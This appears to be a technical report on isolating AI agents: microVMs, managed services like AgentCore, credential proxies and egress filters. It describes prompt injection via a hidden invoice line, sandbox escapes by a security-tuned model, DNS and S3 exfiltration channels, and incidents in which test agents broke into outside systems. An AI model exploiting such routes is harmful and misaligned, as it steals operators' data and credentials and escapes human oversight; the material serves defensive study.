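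The runC product does badly partly because it starts its containers in privileged mode, which switches off Docker's filter. The zero for libkrun is most likely due to few people having looked for flaws, so it isn't evidence of safety. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no academic study of libkrun and no project that continuously tests it with random inputs. Over the same two years, the Linux kernel had about 3,500 published flaws. Most could matter to a container, but few could matter to a host that guests can reach only through a small set of virtual devices.

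Products with the same design also differ in their defaults. For example, arrakis, which is built on Cloud Hypervisor, by default gave ordinary programs in the guest working access to the KVM functions for starting further virtual machines. Few agents need this access, and it considerably enlarges the attack surface.

Firecracker had five published flaws by May 2026. Three date from before 2021, and one of those, a memory error in a virtual connection between guest and host, might have allowed an escape. The other two appeared in 2026, one in a virtual device and one in the jailer, although nobody had published a complete attack using either. The developers released fixes on the day they announced the flaws, but products built on these engines were much slower to adopt them. As of late May 2026, arrakis had last updated Cloud Hypervisor in February 2025, and the version of E2B that customers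 run themselves had kept the same default Firecracker release for 399 days. An operator who picks a strong design may therefore be running a version with publicly known flaws.

### The Trail of Bits test

In August 2026, Dinaburg, of the security company Trail of Bits, tested whether a model could break out of a full virtual machine. GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model specialised in computer security, had to escape the QEMU/KVM machine that Dinaburg normally uses as a sandbox and read a file on the host. It escaped repeatedly, at first through published flaws and, after Dinaburg updated the software, through several that nobody had reported before.

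Dinaburg alone tested this, on one computer, with a model that had been told to escape and could work for hours. He started the agent on the host and gave it remote access to the virtual machine, so that it could continue after a crash. This let the agent examine the host's software and settings, which an agent confined to the virtual machine would mostly have to guess. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's tests, 28 probes from inside Firecracker revealed nothing that identified the host. The host's protections against processor flaws were also off in Dinaburg's test. The agent tried to exploit this, but the results were too unreliable to use. Dinaburg counts three escapes, but the first attempt crashed the host before the agent could read the file.

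These conditions make the test a poor guide to how often an agent would escape in ordinary use, but they don't undermine the finding that a capable model can discover new flaws in a current version of QEMU and the code around it. An attacker could also search for such flaws on their own similar computer, then use them against someone else's.

Dinaburg concludes that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface for such agents and that even a display adds to it (quoted in Schneier, *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, 2026). The obvious remedy is to use fewer devices, which Dinaburg tried with Firecracker. Fame Systems' *Sandboxing Test* (2026) reports that the model crashed the host but did not escape. Dinaburg thinks it might have escaped with more time but considers Firecracker a much harder target. A host crash is still serious on a shared server because it also stops every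 other customer's machine.

A smaller design can avoid some of the unreported flaws, but not necessarily all of them. The last successful attack combined weaknesses in QEMU, libslirp and KVM, according to the news site CyberInsider. Firecracker uses neither QEMU nor libslirp, but it depends on KVM.

Faster patching would have stopped the earlier attacks, for which the agent needed much less searching, but it might not have stopped the last one. That attack combined three flaws that had no patch with one in KVM that the Linux developers had already fixed, though the fix had not reached Dinaburg's system. Faster patching would have removed only the KVM flaw, and the agent might have found a replacement. Dinaburg's host ran Debian 12, an older version of Linux that receives some fixes late or not at all. *VMs won't contain Cyber-capable Agents, AWS AI Security Analyst, Decompilers vs LLMs*,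 from the newsletter tl;dr sec, quotes Dinaburg as now calling a distribution with rapid updates "a requirement". Models can read published fixes to source code and work out which flaw each one removes, so the time between a fix's publication and its installation has become more dangerous.

### PwnEscape

Firecracker's good result did not last long. From August, Vercel offered up to $50,000 for each flaw that broke the isolation of its sandboxes, each a container inside a Firecracker microVM. Paulos Yibelo, a researcher at pwn.ai, found one. *PwnEscape* (Blanco, 2026) explains that the flaw was in the networking code of the host's Linux kernel, although Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) placed it in KVM. The kernel mishandled information that guests supply about a packet's checksum, a number used to detect transmission errors.

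The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that the flaw let a guest read host memory in Vercel's live service, but that Yibelo ran code on a host only in a laboratory. In November, OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026) reported a demonstration that used the same flaw to escape a Firecracker microVM and run code as root on the host. A kernel update fixes the flaw, and some Linux distributions had released it by 22 October.

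PwnEscape shows that an attacker who can reach the host's kernel through network packets doesn't need to take over Firecracker first, and the jailer and the 55-call filter restrict only the Firecracker process. This contradicts the common assumption about microVMs, stated by Andronchik and Lokhmakov in May, that a flaw in the host's kernel would allow an escape only if the program emulating the devices also had a flaw. The number of devices and all the host code that handles their data both matter for security.

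MicroVMs remain the better choice for code that nobody has checked. Firecracker withstood a model that defeated QEMU, and the flaw that did let an attack through was in the host's kernel, where an update could remove it. Operators who don't update promptly lose much of this advantage. How much a microVM adds when an operator already limits an agent's permissions strictly is less clear. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of what agents execute and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs and permission systems against each other on a common benchmark. Trail of Bits recommends using both isolation and strict permissions, according to CyberInsider, with fresh environments, short runs and as few credentials, devices and network connections as the task allows.

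### The invoice agent behind a second kernel

The supplier's hidden instruction would work almost as well here as in a container, because it uses only what the agent already has. The agent could still post a false total and send the invoices and any keys in the guest out over an open network. It could also change the original invoices if the operator shared them through a writable folder instead of copying them onto a virtual disk. The employee would again see a normal reply. An administrator might notice even less than with a container, because a virtual machine's programs don't appear in the host's process list. An attacker with root in the guest could also alter any log kept inside it. A firewall on the host, such as the one Vercel places outside its microVMs, could block the transfer and record the attempt.

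## Serverless functions and managed agent services

An organisation that doesn't want to run its own microVMs can use a serverless service instead. One built for agents is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened to all customers in October 2025. Three security companies have published attacks on it. The credentials and network connections inside the microVMs were enough for these attacks, so none of them broke out of a microVM.

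### A session from request to removal

AgentCore's Runtime hosts the agent program, including the harness. Its Code Interpreter is a separate sandbox to which an agent can send scripts it has written. According to AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* and its security guidance, a Runtime session goes like this:

1. The customer's application sends a request with a session identifier. AgentCore authenticates the caller, using either a signature made with AWS credentials or a signed token from the company's login service.
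2. If no machine is running for that identifier, AgentCore starts a microVM with its own processor share, memory and files, and loads the agent's code.
3. The agent runs its loop. Later requests with the same identifier reach the same microVM, so the agent still has its files and conversation. A caller with the right permission can also send shell commands directly to the microVM, without involving the model.
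4. After 15 minutes without work, or 8 hours in total, AgentCore destroys the microVM and clears its memory. AWS's *LifecycleConfiguration* lets the customer set either limit anywhere from 60 seconds to 8 hours.

The identifier remains valid after the microVM is gone. A later request that uses it gets a new, empty machine, unless the customer has set up session storage, which restores the old files. An agent with a week-long job may need those files, but session storage also restores any file an attacker has planted.

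AWS Lambda, Amazon's ordinary serverless service, also uses Firecracker microVMs but suits short tasks. Mallesh's *Agentic AWS* gives its time limit as 15 minutes, which an agent can easily exceed while waiting for a model. The harness would then have to save the conversation elsewhere and continue in a new call. Lambda may also reuse a machine for the next call to the same function, even if that call serves a different user, so files from an earlier call may or may not still be there. If an agent leaves one client's invoices in a temporary folder, the next client's session may be able to read them.

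AgentCore avoids this by giving each session its own microVM, but it no longer does so in every case. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describe an option, added in August 2026, to run agents on ordinary virtual machines in the customer's account. Sessions on these machines can last 14 days and several agents can share a machine, so the customer has to decide which agents can safely run together.

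### Who is responsible for what

The table follows the division of duties in AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*.

| Task | Responsible |
|---|---|
| Keeping microVMs apart and securing the network infrastructure | AWS |
| Patching the operating system's kernel | AWS |
| Patching the programming language's software | AWS for plain code, the customer for container images |
| Matching sessions to users | Customer |
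| Limiting the agent's permissions and network access | Customer |
| Securing the agent's code, its add-on packages and the commands it runs | Customer |
| Preventing prompt injection | Customer |

AgentCore doesn't check which user a session belongs to. Suppose an accounting website accepts the session identifier from the user's browser. An employee who submits a colleague's identifier could then use the colleague's microVM, which still has the colleague's invoices on its disk. To prevent this, the website's server has to keep its own record of who owns each session.

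An application can also tell AgentCore which user an agent is acting for, so that the agent can access outside services on that user's behalf. AgentCore accepts a plain user name without verifying it. AWS recommends signed login tokens instead, because an unverified name might let one user impersonate another.

Running each session in its own microVM doesn't isolate data that users store elsewhere. An agent's sessions normally share one execution role, the set of AWS permissions that the customer grants the agent. If that role can read every employee's invoices in a storage bucket, an instruction injected into any session can make the agent read them all. Since October 2026, customers have been able to write a single policy that restricts each session to its own data.

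### Credentials from the metadata service

Programs in the microVM obtain temporary credentials for the role from the metadata service. This is ambient authority, because the service gives the credentials to any code that requests them, whether the developer or the model wrote it. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns customers that this applies in every network mode.

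AWS added that page after research from 2025. Sonrai Security's *Sandboxed to Compromised* examined the Code Interpreter's Sandbox mode, which AWS then described as having no external network access. A filter rejected code that explicitly contained the metadata service's address, but Sonrai easily bypassed the filter and obtained the credentials.

Sandbox mode let code in the interpreter reach Amazon's S3 storage service but not, for example, the AWS service that manages identities. However, the credentials also worked outside the sandbox, so a thief could use them from another computer to do everything the role allowed.

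AWS replied that access to the metadata service was expected behaviour and that customers were responsible for giving the role suitable permissions. This is a fair answer to Sonrai's scenario, in which the attacker is already allowed to run code in the interpreter and wants the role's greater permissions. If the role has no more permissions than the attacker, the incentive disappears. A supplier who has planted an instruction in an invoice, unlike Sonrai's attacker, cannot see the interpreter's output directly and still needs a way to get the credentials out.

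### Name lookups that left the sandbox

BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) described a way for a script in the sandbox to communicate with an outside server. Sandbox mode blocked ordinary connections to the internet but allowed domain name system (DNS) lookups of any name. Programs use these lookups to find a website's numerical address before connecting to it. Other servers pass the query on until it reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. A script can therefore hide data in the name it looks up, and the owner can hide commands in the answer.

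In BeyondTrust's demonstration, the planted instruction was in a spreadsheet, much like the one in the invoice. Once the interpreter ran the resulting code, the researchers could control it from outside. They used its role to list the account's storage buckets and copy out made-up customer records, keys and revenue figures. They also noted that the interpreter comes with more than 270 third-party packages, any of which could open the same channel if an attacker had tampered with it.

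AWS blocked the channel on 15 April 2026, seven and a half months after BeyondTrust reported it on 1 September 2025. AWS had deployed a fix on 1 November 2025, but by 17 November it had withdrawn the fix "due to other factors". In December it decided to change the documentation instead. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, independently found the same channel and published its findings in April. Its researchers became suspicious when the metadata service returned a link for uploading logs to Amazon's storage, since a machine without network access would have no use for one. They also warned that customers often attach powerful roles to Sandbox interpreters because they trust the isolation.

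In a statement quoted by BeyondTrust, AWS said the service worked as expected. It said Sandbox mode was for work with data in S3, which programs need DNS lookups to find. AWS recommended VPC mode, which places the interpreter in a private network controlled by the customer, to anyone who needed complete isolation. The need to reach S3 is a reason to allow lookups of S3's own names, but not of every name on the internet. AWS's later fix shows that it could allow the first without the second. In *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, Gebala (2026) reports retesting Sandbox mode on 26 April and finding that it still resolved AWS names but not outside names.

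Unit 42's report also led AWS to change access to the metadata service. The service used to return credentials in response to a single plain web request, so an attacker might get even an agent that couldn't run code to fetch them with its tool for reading web pages. The second version of the service first requires a token, which an ordinary page-fetching tool usually can't request. AWS has allowed only this version for newly deployed agents since 14 February 2026, and customers can require it for older ones. A script running in the microVM can still request the token and use it to get the credentials.

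Unit 42 also found that AWS's starter toolkit for deploying agents gave each agent, by default, a role that could read the memories of every other agent in the account, download their container images, and run code in any Code Interpreter. An attacker who controlled a minor agent could use its role to reach a more powerful agent. AWS responded that such roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to the documentation. The toolkit's successor still grants broad permissions, with a similar warning.

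### What still gets out

The lookup channel from Sandbox mode is closed, but the mode still allows access to S3, including other people's buckets. Sonrai Security's *Global S3* used an outside bucket to send commands to a Sandbox interpreter and collect the results. Gebala had suggested that limiting the role's permissions would prevent this kind of theft, but in Sonrai's tests an interpreter with no role could still read from and write to an outsider's bucket. AWS can't know which buckets a customer needs, and Sonrai calls the access intended behaviour rather than a vulnerability.

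The table combines Gebala's measurements with Sonrai's findings for the Code Interpreter.

| Network mode | Ordinary internet connections | Lookups of outside names | Outsiders' S3 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Open | Open | Open |
| Sandbox | Blocked | Blocked since April 2026 | Open |
| VPC with no internet route | Blocked | Open | Blocked unless the customer adds a route to S3 |
| The same, with a DNS firewall | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked unless the customer adds a route to S3 |

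VPC mode can be leakier than Sandbox mode. Gebala's private network had no internet connection, but it could still resolve google.com because AWS's resolver forwards such queries to the internet. Gebala didn't try to send data out this way, but DNS lookups are enough to do it. A DNS firewall that allowed only a short list of names blocked the lookup. If the agent also needs S3, the customer can add a route with a policy that lists the permitted buckets.

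AWS's *Resource management* now describes Sandbox mode as having "limited external network access." An automated AWS compliance check, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, fails interpreters in Public or Sandbox mode because neither counts as private.

The metadata service still gives credentials to any code in the microVM. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* showed that permission to send shell commands to a Runtime is enough to steal the credentials for the agent's role if the Runtime authenticates callers by AWS signature. The commands run as root and bypass the model and its safety filters. AWS's ready-made full-access policy includes this permission, so a company may have granted it to many employees unintentionally.

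BeyondTrust also found that the account's audit log records the creation of these resources but, by default, not the calls an attacker would use to extract credentials. A Runtime's own log does record the shell commands, but a Code Interpreter doesn't log the code it receives until the customer sets up logging.

The simplest protection is to create the Code Interpreter without a role, which AgentCore permits, so that it has no AWS credentials to steal. The harness, which does need a role, runs in a different microVM and passes the interpreter only the data for the task.

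### Isolation inside a language runtime

Cloudflare Workers, another serverless service, runs JavaScript in V8, the engine from Google's Chrome browser, instead of starting a virtual machine for each customer. V8 can keep many programs apart inside a single process. Each program gets its own region of memory, called an isolate, and its code can't refer to anything outside it. An isolate has no kernel to boot, so it starts within milliseconds and uses little memory.

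The language engine, V8, is therefore the main barrier between customers. It is large and complicated, and researchers regularly find memory errors in it. An attacker who exploits one may be able to read other customers' data in the same process without getting past a second kernel. Cloudflare reduces the danger by confining the whole process in an outer sandbox, separating customers by how much it trusts them, and installing V8 updates quickly. It also stops a program's clock from advancing during a calculation, because precise timing helps attackers infer secrets from a shared processor.

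A Worker could add up the invoice amounts, but it can't run a shell or the other ordinary Linux programs that a coding agent needs. However, it handles credentials more safely than a metadata service does. The customer connects a Worker to a storage bucket through a "binding", an object that the code can use but contains no key. Hijacked code could misuse the bucket while it ran, but it couldn't steal a credential to use elsewhere.

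Anthropic's managed agents offer a full Linux environment with similar protection, since the harness and access tokens stay outside the sandbox. AgentCore customers can come close to this by using a Code Interpreter without a role, but they have to choose this setup themselves.

### Attacks on the bill

An attacker can cause a company a financial loss without stealing anything by flooding its serverless functions with work, because the provider starts more machines to handle the load and charges the company for them. A server the company runs itself would slow down instead.

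In December 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing* listed $0.1276 per virtual processor per hour and $0.0169 per gigabyte of memory per hour for sessions on Arm processors. AWS doesn't charge for processor time while the agent waits for the model. If the invoice agent uses one processor for one minute and holds 1 GB of memory for 25 minutes, including the idle period at the end, the session costs about $0.009.

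If an attacker keeps two processors and 8 GB of memory busy, one session costs the customer 2 × $0.1276 + 8 × $0.0169, or about $0.39 an hour. By default, an account in either of the two AWS regions with the largest quotas can have 5,000 active sessions and start 25 new ones a second, so an attacker could reach the cap in 200 seconds. The customer would then pay about $1,950 an hour, or nearly $47,000 a day. The attacker would need stolen credentials or a public website that starts a session for every visitor.

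An injected instruction that controls only one session can run up only about $3.12 in computing charges over the full 8 hours. Paid tools cost more. AWS's web search costs $7 per 1,000 queries after a free monthly allowance, so an agent that made one query a second for 8 hours would add about $200. Model charges are extra, and they can grow with every step because the harness sends the model a longer conversation each time.

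Shorter time limits stop a runaway session but not an attacker who keeps sending requests, since the next request starts a new microVM. To stop the attacker, the customer's own application has to limit sessions per user. AgentCore's gateway, an optional entry point in front of the agent, can also limit how many requests each caller makes. This limit works only if callers can't reach the Runtime directly, and the gateway lets requests through when the limiter fails. AWS also publishes the number of active sessions every minute, which a customer can use to trigger an alarm.

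The cap of 5,000 sessions limits the bill too, but an attacker who uses every session locks out real users. A customer who raises the cap to prevent this also raises the largest possible bill.

### The invoice agent in a managed service

Suppose the agent runs in AgentCore's Runtime and sends its scripts to a Code Interpreter in Sandbox mode, whose role can read and write the invoice bucket. The supplier's hidden instruction could make the agent run a script that reads all the invoices and the role's credentials. An upload to the outside address would fail, but one to the supplier's S3 bucket would succeed. The script could also overwrite the invoices, and the harness could post a false total. The employee would see a normal reply, and any later use of the stolen credentials would be recorded in AWS's audit log under the agent's role. There might be no record of the script after AgentCore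 destroyed the microVM, unless the customer had turned on logging for the interpreter. If the interpreter had no role and ran in VPC mode with a DNS firewall and no route to outside buckets, the script could read only the invoices the harness gave it and would have no direct way to send them out.

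## Credentials and outbound network access

The attacks on AgentCore needed only the credentials and network connections that its agents already had, and most useful agents have both. Pirch and colleagues point out that an agent acting for a user needs keys for its model and logins for the user's accounts, and that many tasks also need an internet connection. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, writes that "Isolation without egress control contains the process, not its consequences", where egress is data leaving an environment over the network. Tuttle writes for Vercel, which sells sandboxes with egress controls, but the AgentCore attacks support the point.

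### Ambient authority

Code in the invoice agent's sandbox gains ambient authority if the operator stores the accounting key in an environment variable, a named value that programs there can read. The agent needs the key only once a month, to post a single sum. But the program that extracts text from the invoices can also read it, and so can any script the model writes, including one that follows the supplier's hidden instruction. That script has access to the accounts because it runs in the sandbox, even though nobody decided to grant it access.

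Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, argues that the danger arises when an agent's authority exceeds what the task requires and outsiders can influence the tool calls that use it. No software needs to malfunction. Goel distinguishes six kinds of risk, which often occur together:

- Capability–intent mismatch: the agent has a more powerful tool than its job requires, such as a full command line for adding up invoices.
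- Ambient authority leakage: a tool call uses permissions from the environment that the task didn't call for, as in the example of the accounting key.
- Indirect secret exposure: a secret gets out through a side channel. For instance, a failed posting may write the accounting key into an error log.
- State persistence: a change outlasts the session. If the agent alters a supplier's bank details, next month's payments go to the wrong account.
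- Prompt injection, as with the hidden line in the invoice.
- Composition: steps that are harmless alone become harmful together. Reading a folder, writing a summary and sending an e-mail are all normal office work, but in sequence they can carry the invoices out of the company.

### Pipelines with more power than the sandbox

Software companies often let agents start a build or deployment pipeline, an automated sequence that tests a program and installs the new version on the company's servers. The pipeline runs on other machines and needs powerful credentials because it changes live systems. An agent that can start one therefore has indirect access to far more than its own sandbox contains. Goel calls this "privilege amplification".

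Suppose the company keeps the invoice-totalling script in a code repository. The agent's sandbox has no accounting key and no internet connection, but the agent is allowed to save a new version of the script and start the pipeline. The hidden instruction could make the agent add a few lines to the script, which the pipeline would then run with its own keys and network access. The sandbox would not prevent this even when working as intended, because the harmful code runs in the pipeline.

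Pipeline logs are also a risk because they sometimes contain tokens and the agent can often read the logs. Goel also warns that an agent may bypass the approval a deployment normally needs by starting several pipelines in a row. An operator therefore has to treat the permissions of everything an agent can start as the agent's own. As a precaution, operators can test agent-written code in a pipeline that has no production keys and have a person review the code before another pipeline installs it.

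### Goel's experiment

Goel tested four of the six risks on an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The agent had five tools, which let it read files, write files, run shell commands, make web requests and start a pipeline. Goel ran each of the four scenarios ten times without defences and ten times with one simple defence, for 80 runs in all. Goel counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond the task, for example by using a privileged tool unnecessarily, reading a secret or sending data out.

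| Scenario | Defence | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it | Task success, without and with | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent uses the shell where file tools would do | A list of permitted tools | 40% | 0% | 70%, 60% | +36 seconds |
| Agent follows instructions planted in a repository file | A filter on file contents | 90% | 50% | 100%, 100% | +3,219 seconds |
| Agent reads secrets from environment variables | Removing the secrets from the environment | 100% | 0% | 100%, 100% | +23 seconds |
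| Pipeline script sends secrets out | Checking the script against a policy | 100% | 0% | 100%, 100% | −208 seconds |

The 40% in the first row is less alarming than the other figures because no secrets leaked in those runs. In the other three scenarios, every unsafe run leaked a secret. The agent finished sooner with the policy check because it made fewer exploratory tool calls, and took longer with the content filter because it kept retrying when it met filtered text. Goel doesn't say whether the times cover one run or all ten.

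We can learn little about the model from the zeros in the first and third rows, since an agent can't use a tool it doesn't have or leak a key that isn't there. The defences in those rows are still attractive because they work whatever the model does, whereas the content filter has to recognise hostile text, and half the runs with the filter still leaked a secret.

With only ten runs per condition, the figures are rough. A defence that let through 26% of attacks would still produce ten safe runs in a row about 5% of the time, so zero unsafe runs doesn't prove that a defence is reliable. The evidence for the content filter is weaker still. Unsafe runs fell from nine to five with the filter, but if it had no effect, a drop at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Goel also tested only one model, which OpenAI has since replaced, and chose each defence to fit its own artificial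 scenario. The experiment was meant to illustrate the risks, and Goel applies the rates only to this setup.

### Tokens that permit less

An operator can start by removing every key that the task doesn't need. The remaining keys are usually bearer credentials, which work for anyone who holds them, from any computer, until they expire or someone cancels them. Thieves value such credentials even where no agent is involved. Trend Micro describes an intrusion, disclosed in April 2026, in which attackers used compromised Google Workspace tokens from the company Context.ai to enter Vercel's internal systems. The attackers exposed the environment variables of a reportedly limited number of customers' projects.

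A token that expires quickly and permits only a few actions is worth much less to a thief. Vercel's sandboxes let a customer issue one for a particular job:

1. The agent's script sends a request to the accounting system without a credential.
2. Vercel's firewall redirects the request to a proxy, a go-between program that the customer controls. It attaches a signed token that identifies the customer's team, the project and the sandbox.
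3. The proxy checks the token's signature, issuer and expiry time, and whether the token was issued for this proxy.
4. The proxy exchanges this proof of identity for a narrow credential, such as permission to post one entry to one ledger within the next ten minutes, and forwards the request with it.

The supplier could do little with that credential, even if it leaked. However, a short lifetime doesn't help if the agent follows an injected instruction immediately, and an agent allowed to post only one entry can still post a false total. Narrow tokens also take work to manage, and an agent whose task changes halfway through may lack the permission it needs.

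When many employees share one agent that has company-wide credentials, someone who isn't allowed to see the payroll files can ask the agent for them. An attacker who takes over that person's account can do the same. Goel recommends "on-behalf-of" tokens, which limit the agent to the current user's permissions. After the employee logs in, the harness exchanges the login for a token that represents the employee. The accounting system then checks the employee's permissions before it answers, and its records show who the agent was acting for.

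Giving the agent a token with the permissions of the employee who starts it limits what employees can obtain through the agent, but it doesn't protect data they may already see. If an accountant with access to every invoice starts the agent, a hidden instruction can make it read every invoice. The token therefore also needs a narrow scope. Overnight work is harder to arrange with such a token than with a permanent account for the agent, because no user is logged in.

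### Adding the key outside the sandbox

The agent doesn't need to hold a key at all if a proxy outside the sandbox adds it to each request. The difficulty is that requests to most services travel over encrypted connections, which a proxy can't normally read or change. Docker, Vercel and Cloudflare solve this with certificates, the signed files with which a server proves its identity. The process is roughly as follows:

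1. The system creates a certificate authority, an issuer of certificates, for one sandbox and adds it to the issuers that programs in the sandbox trust.
2. The agent's script sends its request without the real key. In Docker's version, the sandbox contains only a placeholder.
3. The proxy intercepts the connection and presents a certificate from the new authority in the destination's name. The script accepts it, so the encrypted connection ends at the proxy.
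4. The proxy checks where the request is going, looks up the matching key and inserts it.
5. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection to the real destination and forwards the request.

Keeping a service's key outside the sandbox prevents code inside from copying it. The certificate authority's signing key also has to stay outside, since anyone who had it could impersonate other websites to the sandbox. Cloudflare (2026) keeps the signing key in a separate process and never shares it between sandboxes. Cloudflare's proxy also starts using a service's new key from the next request, so an operator can replace the key without restarting anything.

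A hijacked agent can still use the key through the proxy while the session lasts. The operator can limit this with rules on what a request may contain, for example by adding the accounting key only to requests that post a new entry. According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, a request that matches none of these rules still goes to the permitted website, but without the key. To block such requests, the operator has to add a final rule that rejects everything else. Vercel's firewall also can't add credentials to connections that use the Postgres protocol, so an agent that works directly with a Postgres database needs some other protection.

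The proxy holds the real keys, so sending them to the wrong server defeats its purpose. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026) reports a flaw that allowed this. A "kit", a packaged agent configuration that may come from a third party, lists the domains that should receive a key, and the developer approves the list once. Docker stored the approved domains but never checked them again. A later version of the kit could name a different server, and the proxy would send the real key there without asking the developer.

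Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw and demonstrated it with a dummy key. Docker fixed it on 30 November 2026, in version 0.55.0, and nobody has reported a real attack. The supplier in the invoice example couldn't have used this flaw, because the attack required control of a kit that the developer had already approved. But a developer whose key did leak would have had trouble noticing, because the log recorded only a permitted connection, not that the proxy had added a key.

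### How outbound filters decide

Protecting the keys isn't enough, because the invoices are also valuable and the agent has to read them. To stop them from leaking, the operator has to restrict where the sandbox can send data. By default, Vercel's sandboxes can connect to the whole internet. Vercel's filter runs on the host, where code in the sandbox can't switch it off. It checks addresses, domain names and, for domains with special rules, the decrypted request. Other filters may also check the server's certificate.

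| What the filter checks | What this achieves | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The destination's numerical address | Works for every kind of traffic | Which of the many websites at a shared address the request is for |
| The website's name, sent at the start of an encrypted connection | Distinguishes websites that share an address | A different name inside the encrypted request |
| The server's certificate | Exposes a server that can't prove it owns the name | Which website the request is for, if one certificate covers several |
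| The full request, after decryption | Allows rules on the page, the action and the content | Data that the agent has disguised, and programs that don't use web requests |

Address filters work well for a company's own servers, whose addresses seldom change, but poorly for large cloud services, which move between addresses and share them among customers. In Vercel's firewall, address filters also override the name filter, so code can reach any server in a permitted address range, regardless of its name.

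Name filters are more precise, and they don't require decryption because a program normally sends the website's name before encryption begins. However, the program sends a name again inside the encrypted connection, and the two names can differ. If a permitted website and the supplier's site are on the same large hosting network, a script could send the permitted name first and then request the supplier's site. Many hosting networks reject such requests, but Vercel's firewall doesn't detect the mismatch by default. Vercel recommends permitting only narrow, single-purpose names or using a rule that decrypts the request and corrects the inner name.

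A filter can check the server's certificate instead of trusting the server name that the program announces. This stops a script from connecting to the supplier's own server while announcing the accounting system's name. The check doesn't help when one hosting network serves both websites under one certificate. In TLS 1.3, the current version of the encryption standard, the server also encrypts its certificate, so a filter that only watches the traffic can no longer read it.

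The operator gets the most control by inspecting the full request, using the same technique as the key-adding proxy. For example, the filter could let the agent post a sum to the accounting system but reject an attachment. Programs that keep their own list of trusted certificate issuers will fail until someone adds the sandbox's certificate authority to it. A determined attacker can still get invoice data past the filter by having the agent encode it as ordinary-looking text in a text field.

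These checks don't stop traffic on a channel that the filter doesn't cover, most commonly DNS lookups. *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) describes this gap in AgentCore, and OSV's *Docker Sandboxes network egress allowlist bypass via unfiltered DNS resolution* (2026) records the same gap in Docker's sandboxes. Vercel filters lookups by name unless the customer permits only address ranges.

An empty list of permitted websites can also be ambiguous. Most operators would expect it to block everything, as it does in Vercel's firewall. But GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug in Anthropic's sandbox software that meant it did not properly enforce network restrictions when the list was empty. Version 0.0.16 fixed the bug.

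Tuttle recommends changing the permissions as the work proceeds. The invoice agent could install its software with an open connection, then lose all network access before it reads the first invoice. The harness, which runs outside the sandbox, would post the sum. A script that followed the hidden instruction would then have no connection, and the filter would have no requests to check. This works for tasks whose steps have a clear order. An agent that has to look things up online while it reads untrusted material still needs a list of permitted destinations.

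### Approved servers as relays

Even if a filter permits only approved destinations, data can leak when one of them passes it on. In October 2026, the security start-up AIR disclosed such a flaw in Vercel Sandbox. Smalley (2026) explains it in general terms in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape and leak data*. A program that opens an encrypted connection can present a certificate, just as the server does, and AIR crafted one that an agent could send to an approved server. While handling the certificate, the approved server made a request to the attacker's server that passed on the information. The firewall registered only a permitted connection because the sandbox never contacted the attacker directly.

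AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that Vercel had asked for time because it was not yet clear how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out.

The leak is hard to fix because it depends on the behaviour of a server that Vercel may not control. Decrypting the traffic at the firewall would probably close this route, since the agent's certificate would then never reach the approved server. But Vercel decrypts connections only to domains for which the customer has set special rules, and decrypting everything would break some programs. Until there is a fix, keeping the list of permitted domains short reduces the number of servers that could act as a relay.

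Agents in one of OpenAI's hacking tests used an internal server in a similar way in July 2026. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a store of software packages, to reach the internet and break into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI set out plans for stronger network restrictions in its technical report, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published the same month, describes how Claude models gained access to three outside organisations' systems. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left internet access on, and Anthropic suspended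 all hacking tests that could reach the public internet.

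## Agents on personal computers

A coding agent or assistant on a personal computer usually runs under its user's own account, so it can normally open every file that the user can, including any that hold keys. Operating systems mainly protect users from one another and do much less to separate one user's programs. A company that runs agents on servers, by contrast, chooses which files and keys to put in each sandbox.

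*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports that a developer's machine often brings together in one place source code, SSH keys (which log in to other computers), cloud tokens, browser sessions, the right to publish software packages, and access to live systems. A browser session is a stored token that keeps the user logged in to a website, and a thief who copies it may be able to enter the account without a password. The project folder also often holds a settings file with access tokens, according to the chipmaker NVIDIA. An office laptop has fewer keys, but the invoice agent would still run next to the employee's other documents, saved logins and company e-mail.

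### Operating-system sandboxes

An operating-system sandbox takes some of these rights away from a single program. The program still runs under the user's account and on the computer's ordinary kernel, but the kernel checks a second set of rules before it allows an action. If a sandboxed script tries to change a file in the user's mail folder, the kernel blocks the change because the sandbox rules forbid it, even though the user's permissions allow it. The rules also apply to every program the script starts.

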